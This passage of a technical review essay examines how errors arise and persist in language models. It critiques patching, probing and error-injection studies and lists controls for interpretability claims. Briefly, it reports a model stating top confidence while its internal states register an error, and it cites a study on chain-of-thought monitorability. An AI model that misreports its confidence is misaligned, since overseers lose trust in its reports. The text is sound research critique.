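Akarlar also patched between the right and wrong runs for eight of the 27 prompts, replacing the residual stream at the last token, just after the first written token, one layer at a time. There were three trials per prompt, or 24 for each layer and direction. Damaging patches led to a wrong answer most often at layer 20, in 87.5% of trials. Restoring patches led to a right answer most often at layer 24, in 33.3% of trials.

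Akarlar interprets this asymmetry using dynamical systems theory, in which an attractor is a state or set of states that a system tends to return to after a small disturbance, and its basin of attraction is the surrounding region from which the system returns. On this account, wrong answers have a wide, stable basin that a run easily enters and rarely leaves, while a small disturbance is enough to move a run out of the basin for right answers.

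The choice of layers needs care, because with only 24 trials the rates vary a good deal by chance. The average rate across all layers was 68.5% for damaging patches and 16.0% for restoring patches. If every layer had exactly the same effect, the standard deviation of the observed damaging rates would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.685 \times 0.315}{24}} \approx 0.095$$

The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.091 across layers, so the differences between layers are about as large as chance would produce. If all 28 layers were identical, the best would typically reach about 88%. The same calculation for restoring patches gives about 31%. Both figures are very close to the reported peaks, so there is little reason to think that layer 20 or layer 24 is special.

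The paper also gives different results for what appears to be the same experiment. It reports the success rate of restoring patches at layer 20, just after the first token, as 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% in different places. With 24 trials, these are 3, 5, 7 and 8 successes. The highest figure may belong to layer 24, but the paper tests this figure against the unpatched rate of 10.4% and gets p = 0.025. With 5 successes instead of 8, the difference could easily be due to chance.

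This also weakens the claim that correction needs sustained intervention. Patching layer 20 at one step corrected 12.5% of runs in that experiment, and patching it at four steps in a row corrected 33.3%. But the paper's table of controls gives 33.3% for a single step.

The prompts themselves could explain much of the asymmetry. When Akarlar resampled the eight prompts without a patch, only 10.4% of the answers were right and up to 89.6% were wrong (the paper doesn't say how many were unclassifiable). Ordinary samples across all 27 prompts included 175 right answers and 297 wrong ones out of 540, so the eight prompts seem to have been unusually prone to errors. If a patch merely disturbed the run and the model then answered as it usually does, about 10% of runs would end right and up to 90% wrong, which is a larger asymmetry than the layer averages of 16.0% and 68.5%.

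This comparison is rough, because a patched run keeps the token it has already written. A run that has begun with the right name should stay right more often than a fresh sample. The missing control would patch a right run with a state from another right run of the same prompt and count how often the answer becomes wrong. Akarlar used controls only for restoring patches, including one that copied a state from one wrong run into another. For damaging patches, Akarlar compared the lowest rate, 54.2%, with the share of unpatched answers that were right, 10.4%, but the relevant figure is the share that were wrong. So we can't tell how much of the asymmetry would remain after allowing for the baseline.

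Errors also do not generally damage correct answers easily. In the sign experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, averaged error states almost never made a correct answer wrong.

Some of Akarlar's other evidence for an attractor also has a simpler explanation. The internal states of right and wrong runs moved further apart as the replies grew, but their texts also diverged. In preliminary experiments, Akarlar removed a direction associated with hallucination from the residual stream, and the signal returned within two or three steps. An attractor could have pulled the state back, or later layers could have attended to the wrong words again. Repeating the experiment with attention to those words blocked would help distinguish these explanations.

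The model's states before the first token contained some information about the risk of error. A probe at layer 15 predicted how often each prompt would produce wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.776. But the probe mostly distinguished kinds of prompt, such as simple facts and invented historical events. The correlations were not statistically significant within the categories large enough to test. Akarlar notes that this is consistent with a model that selects a general kind of response before writing, while random sampling determines the rest.

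### Can a model register an error it doesn't correct?

A model that writes out its reasoning may have several chances to detect a mistake. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's internal states whether a written solution had reached the wrong answer. The problems came from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions.

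They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.95 on new problems when it read the last token of the solution. On the same test, probes for four other models scored between 0.72 and 0.85. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, Qwen2.5-3B gave an average of 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

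In one example, the model had to calculate how much milk 52 cows produce in a week if each gives five litres a day. It correctly wrote 260 litres a day but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. The probe gave the solution an error score of 0.932, while the model rated its confidence at 5.

Yuan and colleagues call this hidden awareness because a simple classifier given only the text of the first step scored 0.59, while a probe on the internal states after that step scored 0.79. But their text classifier uses word frequencies and can't check a calculation. Anyone who reads the text can see the mistake about the cows. The first-step probe is more interesting because the mistake may not yet be in the text. However, the probe could be detecting that the problem is hard.

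To control for difficulty, the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Each model had only 13 to 24 problems with both outcomes. Wrong solutions got clearly higher error scores in three of the four models, but the difference was small in Qwen2.5-14B. So the probes probably detect something about individual solutions as well as the difficulty of the problem.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. Choosing the solution with the lowest error score worked no better than taking the most common answer. Asking the model to revise its work lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points, and limiting these requests to answers known to be wrong raised it by only 1 point. Subtracting the probe's error direction during generation raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and the strongest setting lowered it by 6 points in the 3B model.

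They also patched states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Some patches replaced the state completely, while others blended the two:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{wrong}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{correct}}$$

The table shows the share of right answers on problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.33 |
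| Full replacement | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Blend, α = 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Subtract error direction, strength 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Subtract error direction, strength 2 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it registers a problem but can't correct it. The results don't fully support this, since subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.47. All the figures for that model are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 cases and a rise from five right answers to seven. With so few cases, a change this small doesn't establish whether the intervention works.

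The patches are also hard to interpret because the two solutions contain different text. A state taken after "multiply by 7" in one solution may end up in the middle of an unrelated sentence in the other, so it could disrupt the calculation even if it contained the right information. A half-and-half blend may not resemble any state the model produces, which could explain why blending did more damage than full replacement.

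A signal that helps the model find mistakes might still fail these tests, because removing it leaves the mistakes in place and might make the model correct them less often. A better test would strengthen the signal just after a mistake and count how often the model goes back to fix it.

### Inserting a wrong step

Researchers can test how a written mistake affects the text that follows by inserting one. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took solutions in which Gemma-2-9B had reached the right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The changed step might contain a different number or a false claim such as "the answer is clearly (B)".

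Of 21,238 continuations, 45.3% ignored the mistake and still reached the right answer, 26.9% explicitly corrected it, and 27.8% followed it to a wrong answer. The split between ignoring and correcting is unreliable. Among the continuations that did not follow the mistake, the share classed as ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that sorted them. The share that followed the mistake did not depend on those instructions, and two human annotators agreed on every case when deciding only whether the model had followed it.

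A written mistake is often harmless because later positions can attend to the original question and the earlier correct steps instead. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Gemma followed 3.9% of the inserted mistakes. It followed 22.3% on the MMLU test and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of more difficult reasoning tasks. The last figure is probably too high, because annotators judged that some of the continuations counted as following the mistake had ignored it. In their random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, 24% followed it.

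A comparison between two sets of arithmetic problems is more reliable. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, the model followed the mistake 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% for similar changes in GSM8K. One plausible reason is that the model can solve easy problems without relying on the written steps, but needs the intermediate results for hard ones. Llama-3.1-8B was also more likely to follow mistakes on harder tasks. A DeepSeek model trained to reason at length followed far fewer mistakes than either of the other two models.

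Like Yuan and colleagues, Jia and Mu found it easier to read a signal than to use it. Probes predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether Gemma would follow a mistake. Steering along a single direction almost never changed the outcome, and steering along eight directions together changed at most 14 of the 57 continuations that had followed a mistake.

### Do late errors do more harm?

One might expect early mistakes to be worse, because more of the solution depends on them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, found the opposite. They inserted mistakes into correct GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B and had the model continue. For solutions with four steps, the model's normal accuracy was 95.8%. Changing a number lowered it as follows:

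- in step 2, by 14.6 percentage points;
- in step 3, by 29.6 points;
- in step 4, by 51.7 points.

Reversing an operation, such as replacing a plus with a minus, followed a similar pattern. In three-step solutions, a reversal in step 2 lowered accuracy by 17.9 points, and one in step 3 lowered it by 56.8 points. Zhang and colleagues call this late-stage fragility and suggest that the model becomes less likely to change its reasoning as the solution goes on.

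The last step of a school arithmetic problem usually produces the answer, so changing a number there may just give the model a wrong answer to repeat. After a mistake in step 2, the model has two more steps in which it can return to the question or detect a number that doesn't fit. The large effect in the final step is therefore weak evidence of growing commitment. The effect also doubles earlier, between steps 2 and 3, but step 3 is also closer to the answer than step 2.

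In Jia and Mu's experiment, later mistakes did less harm. Gemma followed 33.5% of mistakes inserted a quarter of the way through a solution, 27.4% of those halfway through and 22.5% of those three quarters of the way through. Many of the inserted steps gave a wrong answer directly, so an early mistake could come as close to stating the answer as a late one. This result supports the idea that closeness to the answer explains much of what Zhang and colleagues found.

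However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and Jia and Mu's late mistakes usually came before the final step. Gemma also followed mistakes more often when its solution had more steps left, from 19.7% with one or two steps left to 41.0% with nine or more. This could be because a mistake has more chances to affect later steps, or because problems that need long solutions are harder.

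A direct test would vary an error's position separately from how close it comes to stating the final answer. Researchers could insert the same wrong final answer near the beginning or the end of a solution, and do the same with a wrong intermediate number. If late errors do more harm only when they nearly state the answer, the harm can be explained without supposing that the model has become committed. When Zhang and colleagues changed a number in the last of four steps, the most harmful of their number changes, the model still gave the right answer 44.1% of the time.

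### Errors the model made itself

Inserted mistakes may be easier for a model to correct than natural ones, because the model didn't produce them and might not make them if it repeated the calculation. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on solutions with inserted mistakes, each followed by an acknowledgment of the mistake and the correct step. They then tested the models on new inserted mistakes and on mistakes that ordinarily trained copies of the same models had made.

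The specially trained version of Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted mistakes in small Sudoku puzzles but only 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of natural mistakes but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of inserted ones. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong result again.

The inserted mistakes were not obviously unrealistic. For multiplication, the procedure that generated them could reproduce at least 95% of the exact wrong steps in a sample from each ordinarily trained model. Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from context, because a natural mistake appears in a calculation where the model is prone to make it, while an inserted one can appear anywhere. This suggests that a mistake can persist because whatever caused it is still present, as well as because the model reads it. Jia and Mu's figure of 27.8% may therefore understate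 how often a model follows its own mistakes.

In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that arise naturally when models write long solutions. They arranged the mistakes in each solution as a set of trees. A root is a mistake that no earlier mistake seems to have caused, and its descendants are mistakes that build on it. To find each mistake's parent, they had a language model score earlier mistakes from 1 to 5, starting with the nearest, and chose the first that scored at least 4.

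The researchers then corrected mistakes while Qwen3-8B was still writing. When they corrected a descendant but not its parent, at least one new mistake attributed to that parent soon followed in 84.2% of cases. In a separate experiment, they waited until a small tree had formed, copied the model's stored states, and continued both with and without correcting the root. With the root corrected, the tree had 0.42 times as many mistakes and was 0.51 times as deep as it was without the correction.

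We would expect this if the model keeps reading the original mistake in later steps. In the earlier example, where a model gets 75 for 47 + 38 and doubles it to 150, correcting only the 150 leaves the 75 available for the next calculation. But the two results are not directly comparable because one measures how often any new mistake appears and the other measures the size of a tree. A direct comparison would require correcting roots and descendants at the same point in the same solutions and using the same measure for both.

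The trees are also an interpretation of the text. The language model agreed closely with human experts about which of 500 pairs of mistakes were parent and child, but both were judging whether the later mistake appeared to reuse the earlier one. Two mistakes can look related because the model that made them misunderstood the problem in the same way twice.

Other parts of the paper give reason for caution about its numbers. For each of three models, it reports that its proposed remedy reduces the error measures by exactly the same percentages on three different benchmarks. This is very unlikely, and some of the percentages don't match the figures they summarise. An appendix also still contains an instruction to fill in p-values.

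Corrections can also fail because a model can't delete what it has written. It can write "That should be 85", but the 75 stays in the text and later positions can still attend to it. When Jiang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B about early mistakes during its first solution to a problem, it corrected them 67.1% of the time. In another 32.4% of cases, it changed the wording but continued from the original mistake. To find out whether the old text is responsible, researchers could compare adding a correction with deleting the wrong step and recomputing all later states. If deletion worked better, that would mean the old text still influences the model when it is left in place. If the mistake came back just as often after deletion, the cause would more likely be the problem itself or what the model had learned.

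## When does a patching result mislead about where an error is?

A patch that changes a model's answer can point to the wrong layer or token, because the result also depends on the comparison run, the measure of success and how the rest of the network responds. If researchers try hundreds of layers and positions, the one with the largest effect may look important by chance.

### Noise or a different prompt

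Researchers can create the corrupted run by adding noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, or by swapping in another subject. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but there was hardly any peak there with a swapped subject. A researcher who used only noise would therefore conclude that the MLPs near layer 16 contribute heavily to recalling a fact, but might not single them out if they used only swaps.

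Noise doesn't always give the sharper picture. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping tokens concentrated the effect in fewer layers.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces embeddings unlike any that occurred in training, so later components stop working normally. They found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small, using sentences where Mary and John go to a store and John gives something away. On the original prompts, the heads that copy the correct name gave it 0.58 of their attention on average. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads behaved the same way with the two names' roles reversed. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

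They then restored the earlier heads that steer the copying heads. The normalised logit difference rose to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise, which suggests that the noise disrupted more than the information they meant to remove. The noise also made an early head that helps with the task look harmful. The same concern applies to the study of misremembered facts by Yu, Cao and colleagues, who used noise to create their comparison runs.

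Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible, but the result also depends on which tokens are swapped. When they changed the second "John", they found at most one of the three main copying heads. When they changed the earlier mentions of both names, they found all three with almost every technique. A researcher tracing an error should therefore try several comparison prompts before ruling out a head.

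Even with good prompts, a successful patch may reveal only part of the path. In the invented "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda show that restoring two connections is enough to bring back "Prize", but that breaking any one of three connections removes it. The restoring patches find a slice through the computation that is enough to determine the answer. They also point out that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested, and that a set of components that passes the test may not be the smallest that would.

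### Probabilities and logits

The choice of measure can change which token looks most important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at every token of the subject and added up the effects over all layers. When they damaged the prompt with noise, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times that at its middle tokens by probability, but 0.77 times by logit difference. When they swapped the subject for another instead, the last token had the larger effect by both measures, at 4.33 times by probability and 1.22 times by logit difference.

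Probability can also hide components that work against an answer, because it cannot fall below zero. A late head might strongly suppress "Canberra", but if "Canberra" has a probability of 0.01, patching that head can lower it by at most 0.01. Zhang and Nanda found this problem in GPT-2 small, where a late head lowers the score of the correct name. After the swap, that name had an average probability of 0.03. Patching the head lowered this by 0.022, less than their detection threshold of about 0.027. They did detect the head when they measured the logit difference instead.

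Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the correct answer can mislead, especially when the model is wrong. A model that confidently answers "Sydney" may already give "Canberra" a probability near zero, so a patch that makes "Canberra" even less likely barely changes the measurement. The logit difference between the two answers is usually a better metric.

Restoring several layers together can also exaggerate a peak. When Zhang and Nanda restored windows of three, five and ten MLPs in GPT-2 XL, the peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from summing the single-layer effects. The layers in a window may complete a computation that none of them can do alone, or the joint patch may keep damaged information from passing between them. In either case, the effect belongs to the whole window, not to the middle layer alone. Zhang and Nanda suggest patching single layers first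 and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

### When later layers make up for the change

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed the output of one attention layer at a time while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution.

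Suppose an attention head adds 10 to the logit of "Sydney". With 70% compensation, removing the head lowers the logit by only 3. There are at least two ways this could happen:

- **Backup:** a later head normally adds nothing to "Sydney", but adds 7 once the original head is gone.
- **Less erasure:** a later MLP normally responds to the original head by subtracting 7 from "Sydney", and stops when there is nothing to respond to.

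McGrath and colleagues observed late MLPs that lower the score of the model's most probable token, as the erasure account requires. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda call the loss of this suppression anti-erasure and attribute it to small sets of neurons. They also found that the final normalisation contributes to self-repair. Normalisation divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size, so if removing a head makes the vector 10% smaller, the remaining contributions come out about 11% larger.

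The distinction matters for tracing an error's path. If a backup head takes over, the model has a spare way to produce "Sydney". If an MLP stops erasing, the model may have had only one source for the name and already been cancelling most of that source's effect. Researchers can tell these cases apart by measuring each later component's direct contribution to the "Sydney" logit before and after the ablation. A backup head's contribution rises from 0 to 7, while an erasing MLP's rises from −7 to 0.

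To measure the original head's own contribution, researchers can hold all later components and the normalisation at their original values. Removing the head then lowers the logit by the full 10. Both numbers are worth reporting, because 10 describes what the head writes and 3 describes how much the model's preference depends on it. The two can't simply be converted into each other. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied a great deal between prompts and sometimes raised the answer's score above its original level.

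Self-repair mechanisms have no access to the facts, so they don't check a model's answer for mistakes, despite their name. If a model is about to name "Sydney" as Australia's capital and a patch disrupts that answer, a backup head can restore it just as it would restore "Canberra". The experiments show that later layers can compensate for interference with the computation, but a falsehood that is part of the normal computation isn't interference, and self-repair may preserve it.

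### Small changes that fade

Later layers can also make a small change disappear without any particular component taking over. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the residual stream after the first layer from its state on one prompt towards its state on another. The output barely changed over much of the distance, then changed sharply at a boundary. Models with random weights did not have these stable regions. The boundaries became sharper with training and in larger models.

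*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a related test, which rotates the residual stream slightly at layer 2 without changing its length and measures the effect at the second-to-last layer. Models are more sensitive to some directions than to others, and earlier work found that they resist small changes more strongly when more layers separate the change from the measurement. "Error" here means any small departure from the usual internal state, whether or not the changed state represents something false.

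A stable region can make several components that matter look irrelevant. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" until its state has moved at least 60% of the way towards its state in a truthful run, and three heads each account for a third of that distance. Restoring any one head moves the state 33% of the way and has almost no effect on the answer, while restoring any two moves it 67% of the way and produces "Canberra". A researcher who patched only one head at a time would miss all three. Varying the size of the patch and patching groups of components would reveal the boundary.

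These regions resemble the attractors that Akarlar proposed for wrong answers. However, a stable region would protect right answers too, and these results give no evidence that the regions for wrong answers are wider. An unchanged output also doesn't show that the internal state has returned to where it was, since different states can produce the same answer.

### Patching a direction the model doesn't use

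Researchers often want to patch one piece of information and leave the rest of a state alone. If they think the model represents the city along a direction $v$ of length 1, they can copy only that part of the state:

$$h' = h + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that this kind of intervention can create an illusion. According to the summary of their result in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), it can work through "dormant pathways" unconnected to where the model appears to hold the information.

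A state with only three numbers, $(a, b, c)$, is enough to show how. Let $a$ and $c$ both be 1 when the answer is "Canberra" and −1 when it is "Sydney", while $b$ is always 0. Later layers ignore $a$ and compute the score $2b + c$, where a positive score means "Canberra". The model therefore gets its answer from $c$ alone. Now take a run that answers "Sydney" and copy in different parts of the state from a run that answers "Canberra":

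| Part copied | New state | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | Sydney |
| $c$ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | Canberra |
| $a$ and $b$ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | Sydney |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | Canberra |

The patch in the last row scores a full recovery, although it leaves $c$ at its wrong value. It turns part of a difference in $a$, which has no effect on later layers, into a change in $b$, which does affect them but never varies in ordinary runs. The model then reaches the right answer by a route it doesn't normally use. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, because the search favors directions that combine $a$ and $b$ in this way.

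The table also shows a way to catch the problem. Copying one direction within $a$ and $b$ has the full effect, even though copying all of $a$ and $b$ has none. A direction is suspect when patching it has a large effect but patching the whole component that contains it has none. Researchers can also split the direction into the part that later layers read and the part they don't, and check whether the part they read varies in ordinary runs.

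Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, and showed that it would include some intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argued that the cases found in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The objection to the definition seems fair, since a state in a real model has thousands of numbers, and a direction that does carry the city could easily include a part that later layers ignore. But the example with three numbers shows that a perfect score doesn't identify the model's normal route, so the extra checks are worth making either way.

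Nadaf's own experiments show a similar gap for steering. Nadaf took the average difference between a model's states with and without worked examples in the prompt, and added it to the residual stream. Nadaf tested this on 12 tasks, including antonyms and capitals, in six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the right answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens in at most 10% of cases at any layer. A more flexible probe could find the right answers in five of those ten.

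These lens readings came from runs without steering, so the added direction may have specified the task, and the model may then have worked out the answer. Nadaf also interprets the directions this way, because projecting them onto the vocabulary gave incoherent words. A direction that makes a model answer "Sydney" could likewise encode an instruction that later layers use to produce the name.

### Estimates from gradients

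Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch from the slope of the output score at the unpatched state. *When Attribution Patching Lies* breaks the error of this estimate into two parts:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

As before, $\Delta$ is the exact effect, $\hat{\Delta}$ the estimate and $\delta$ the change to the state. $H$ contains the curvature of the score, which is how fast its slope changes. In the earlier example, the estimate from the slope was 2, but the exact effect was 1. If $\delta^{\top} H \delta$ is −2, adding half of it to the estimate gives 2 − 1 = 1, the exact effect.

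Most of this error comes from how the rest of the network responds. The curvature of the patched component alone had almost no correlation with the curvature of the full network (0.04), and using it to correct the estimates produced errors of more than 750%. Calculating the full curvature term takes one extra backward pass for each component. The same term also gives a warning score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

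In the example, $\tilde{R}$ is 2/4 = 0.5. On Pythia-410M, flagging every estimate with $\tilde{R}$ above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The warning also caught a GPT-2 head that helps detect repeated names. This head ranked 7th among all heads by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who followed up only the top 20 estimates would have missed it. The correction moved it to 12th.

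The table shows how much the correction helped with the five most important components in each case. The errors are percentages of the full range of exact effects. The last column shows the results of dividing the patch into five small steps and correcting each one.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, repeated names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, repeated names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
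| Pythia-410M, repeated names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

In Pythia-410M, the patch changes the state so much that a single correction overshoots. The factual recall results are more worrying because the errors are large and the correction barely reduces them. The researchers created these comparison runs by replacing one token with a random one, which may have made the changes unusually hard to estimate. That can't be the whole explanation, because they did the same for a number-comparison task, where five steps reduced Llama's error from 19.5% to 6.5%. The researchers also write that one step reduces the error by 72% to 90% on attention heads, but only one of the 14 combinations in their main table reaches 72%.

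For now, gradient estimates are weak evidence of where a misremembered fact comes from. They could be especially misleading in a stable region, where the slope is close to zero. The estimate would then be close to zero too, even if the full patch crossed the region's boundary and changed the answer. Researchers should run exact patches on the most promising components and on a random sample of those they left out.

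### Where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used their causal tracing results to choose where to edit a model's knowledge. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer to a question. One would expect an edit to work best at the layer where they had traced the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They used ROME to replace each right answer with a false one, trying nine layers from the first to the last. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability:

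$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

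The last comparison is weak evidence because there was very little variation in success for tracing to explain. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. The high success rate is the more important finding because it shows that an edit can replace a fact at a layer far from where tracing finds it, even for the many facts that tracing places outside the layers researchers usually edit.

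Hase and colleagues report that the result also held for other models, editing methods and measures of success. They then designed an editing task to resemble tracing. The edit has to restore the right answer after noise has damaged the subject. Tracing did help predict success on this task, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

These results weigh against inferring from a trace that a particular layer's weights store a fact, but they don't refute the claim that a state carried information about the fact in a particular run. Tracing replaces a state in one run, whereas an edit changes weights and can create a new source for an answer. Suppose a model retrieves "Canberra" at layer 6, and an edit makes layer 20 add a stronger signal for "Sydney". The model now answers "Sydney", but that doesn't mean layer 20 stored the capital before the edit, or that the state after layer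 6 no longer contains "Canberra".

If an edit at layer 20 changes the model's answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra", the error may still have begun much earlier, because a late change can be enough to correct the answer wherever the error started.

### Choosing the best site on the same data

A scan of six layers and 24 token positions tests 144 sites. If none mattered and each had a 5% chance of passing a significance test, about seven would pass anyway. The site with the largest measured effect will probably also look stronger than it is, because picking the largest measurement favors sites where noise inflated the effect.

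Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a scan of this size in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. At one site, restoring patches seemed to work better on questions where an expert's false claim had changed the model's answer than on control questions. The difference reversed both when they patched the selected sites together and when they tested held-out questions.

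Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out a way to attach honest margins of error to patching results. Researchers first state exactly what they are averaging over, meaning which prompts and which interventions. If they decide in advance to run $n$ independent tests and each score lies between 0 and 1, the true average lies within this distance of the observed one with probability at least $1 - \delta$ (here $\delta$ is the accepted risk of being wrong, not a change in state):

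$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence, 24 tests give a margin of error of 0.28, and a margin of 0.05 requires 738 tests. The formula is cautious, so other methods can give narrower intervals. But several patches on the same prompt are not independent tests, so Akarlar's 24 trials on eight prompts provide less information than 24 trials on different prompts would.

This margin is not valid if researchers keep checking the results and stop when they like what they see. Asiaee therefore recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often one checks. In a test on GPT-2 small, the simplest kind had a margin of 0.070 after 2,000 prompts, and a version that adapts to how much the scores vary reduced this to about 0.005. With that version, 110 prompts were enough to establish that restoring three heads recovers at least 90% of the model's preference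 for the right name. When researchers compare many components, they can correct for this by dividing the accepted risk by the number of components, so that 144 components share a total risk of 5%.

A patching result can also depend on how many values are swapped. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version of it while swapping internal values between images. The two agreed in 98% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 56% when the chance was 50%.

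Asiaee's recovery score sets negative values to zero, so a patch that makes the model less likely to give the right answer scores the same as one that does nothing. An average of such scores, however precisely it is estimated, could conceal the heads that suppress the right answer.

### Controls for a claim about an error's path

Suppose researchers want to show that a model carries "Sydney" from layer 12 to layer 25 and answers wrongly because of it. Their evidence would need at least the following controls:

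1. **More than one comparison run.** Use a truthful run and a neutral run, and add noise only if no suitable prompt exists.
2. **Patches that should do nothing.** Copy states between two runs that both answer "Sydney", and between two that both answer "Canberra". If the answer changes, the copying itself is causing damage.
3. **A different falsehood.** Copy the state from a run that answers "Melbourne" and check that the model now answers "Melbourne".
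4. **Both directions and both logits.** Try restoring and damaging patches, and report the scores of "Sydney" and "Canberra" separately, as well as how often the answer changes.
5. **A test of the connection.** Block the route from layer 12 to layer 25 and leave other routes open. Check whether any later component starts to write "Sydney" only after the patch.
6. **Larger patches before a negative conclusion.** Vary the strength of the patch and try components in groups before deciding that one doesn't matter.
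7. **Exact patches.** Confirm every gradient estimate that the conclusion relies on. If the patch covers only one direction, compare it with a patch of the whole component.
8. **New prompts for the final test.** Choose the layers on one set of prompts and test them on another. Base the margin of error on the number of independent prompts, and allow for the number of sites tried.

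## Does "propagation" describe what happens to an error?

When a patch shows that an early state affects a wrong answer, researchers often write that the error propagates through the model. They use the word in at least three senses:

- **Effect:** a change in one state alters later states.
- **Transmission:** particular content, such as "Sydney", gets from one place to another.
- **Multiplication:** one error produces several others, which produce more, as cases do in an epidemic.

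Every change of state propagates in the sense of having an effect. Akarlar uses the word this way when describing how generation continues after a patch, "with the patched state propagated through all downstream layers". That description would also be true if the patched state contained "Canberra", or if the answer stayed the same. The claim that an error is transmitted is stronger and needs something like the four tests. To establish that errors multiply, researchers would have to count them and show that earlier ones produced later ones.

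### From effects to epidemics

It is easy to slide from one sense to another. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes hallucination as "approximately neutral propagation of early factual errors". The idea rests on singular values, the factors by which a layer stretches or shrinks a small change to the residual stream. Suppose each of 32 layers multiplies a deviation by the same factor $\sigma$:

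$$\text{final deviation} = \sigma^{32} \times \text{initial deviation}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1.05, the deviation grows almost fivefold. If it is 0.95, the deviation shrinks to about a fifth, and if it is 1, the deviation stays the same size. The paper cites evidence that the factor is often close to 1 in directions related to meaning. But the calculation applies to any deviation, including one that moves the state from "Sydney" towards "Canberra". The calculation describes an effect, whereas the term "factual errors" suggests that the layers transmit a falsehood. The paper also uses this property of layers to explain why deviations persist from token to token, although deviations can reach later tokens only through attention or the written text.

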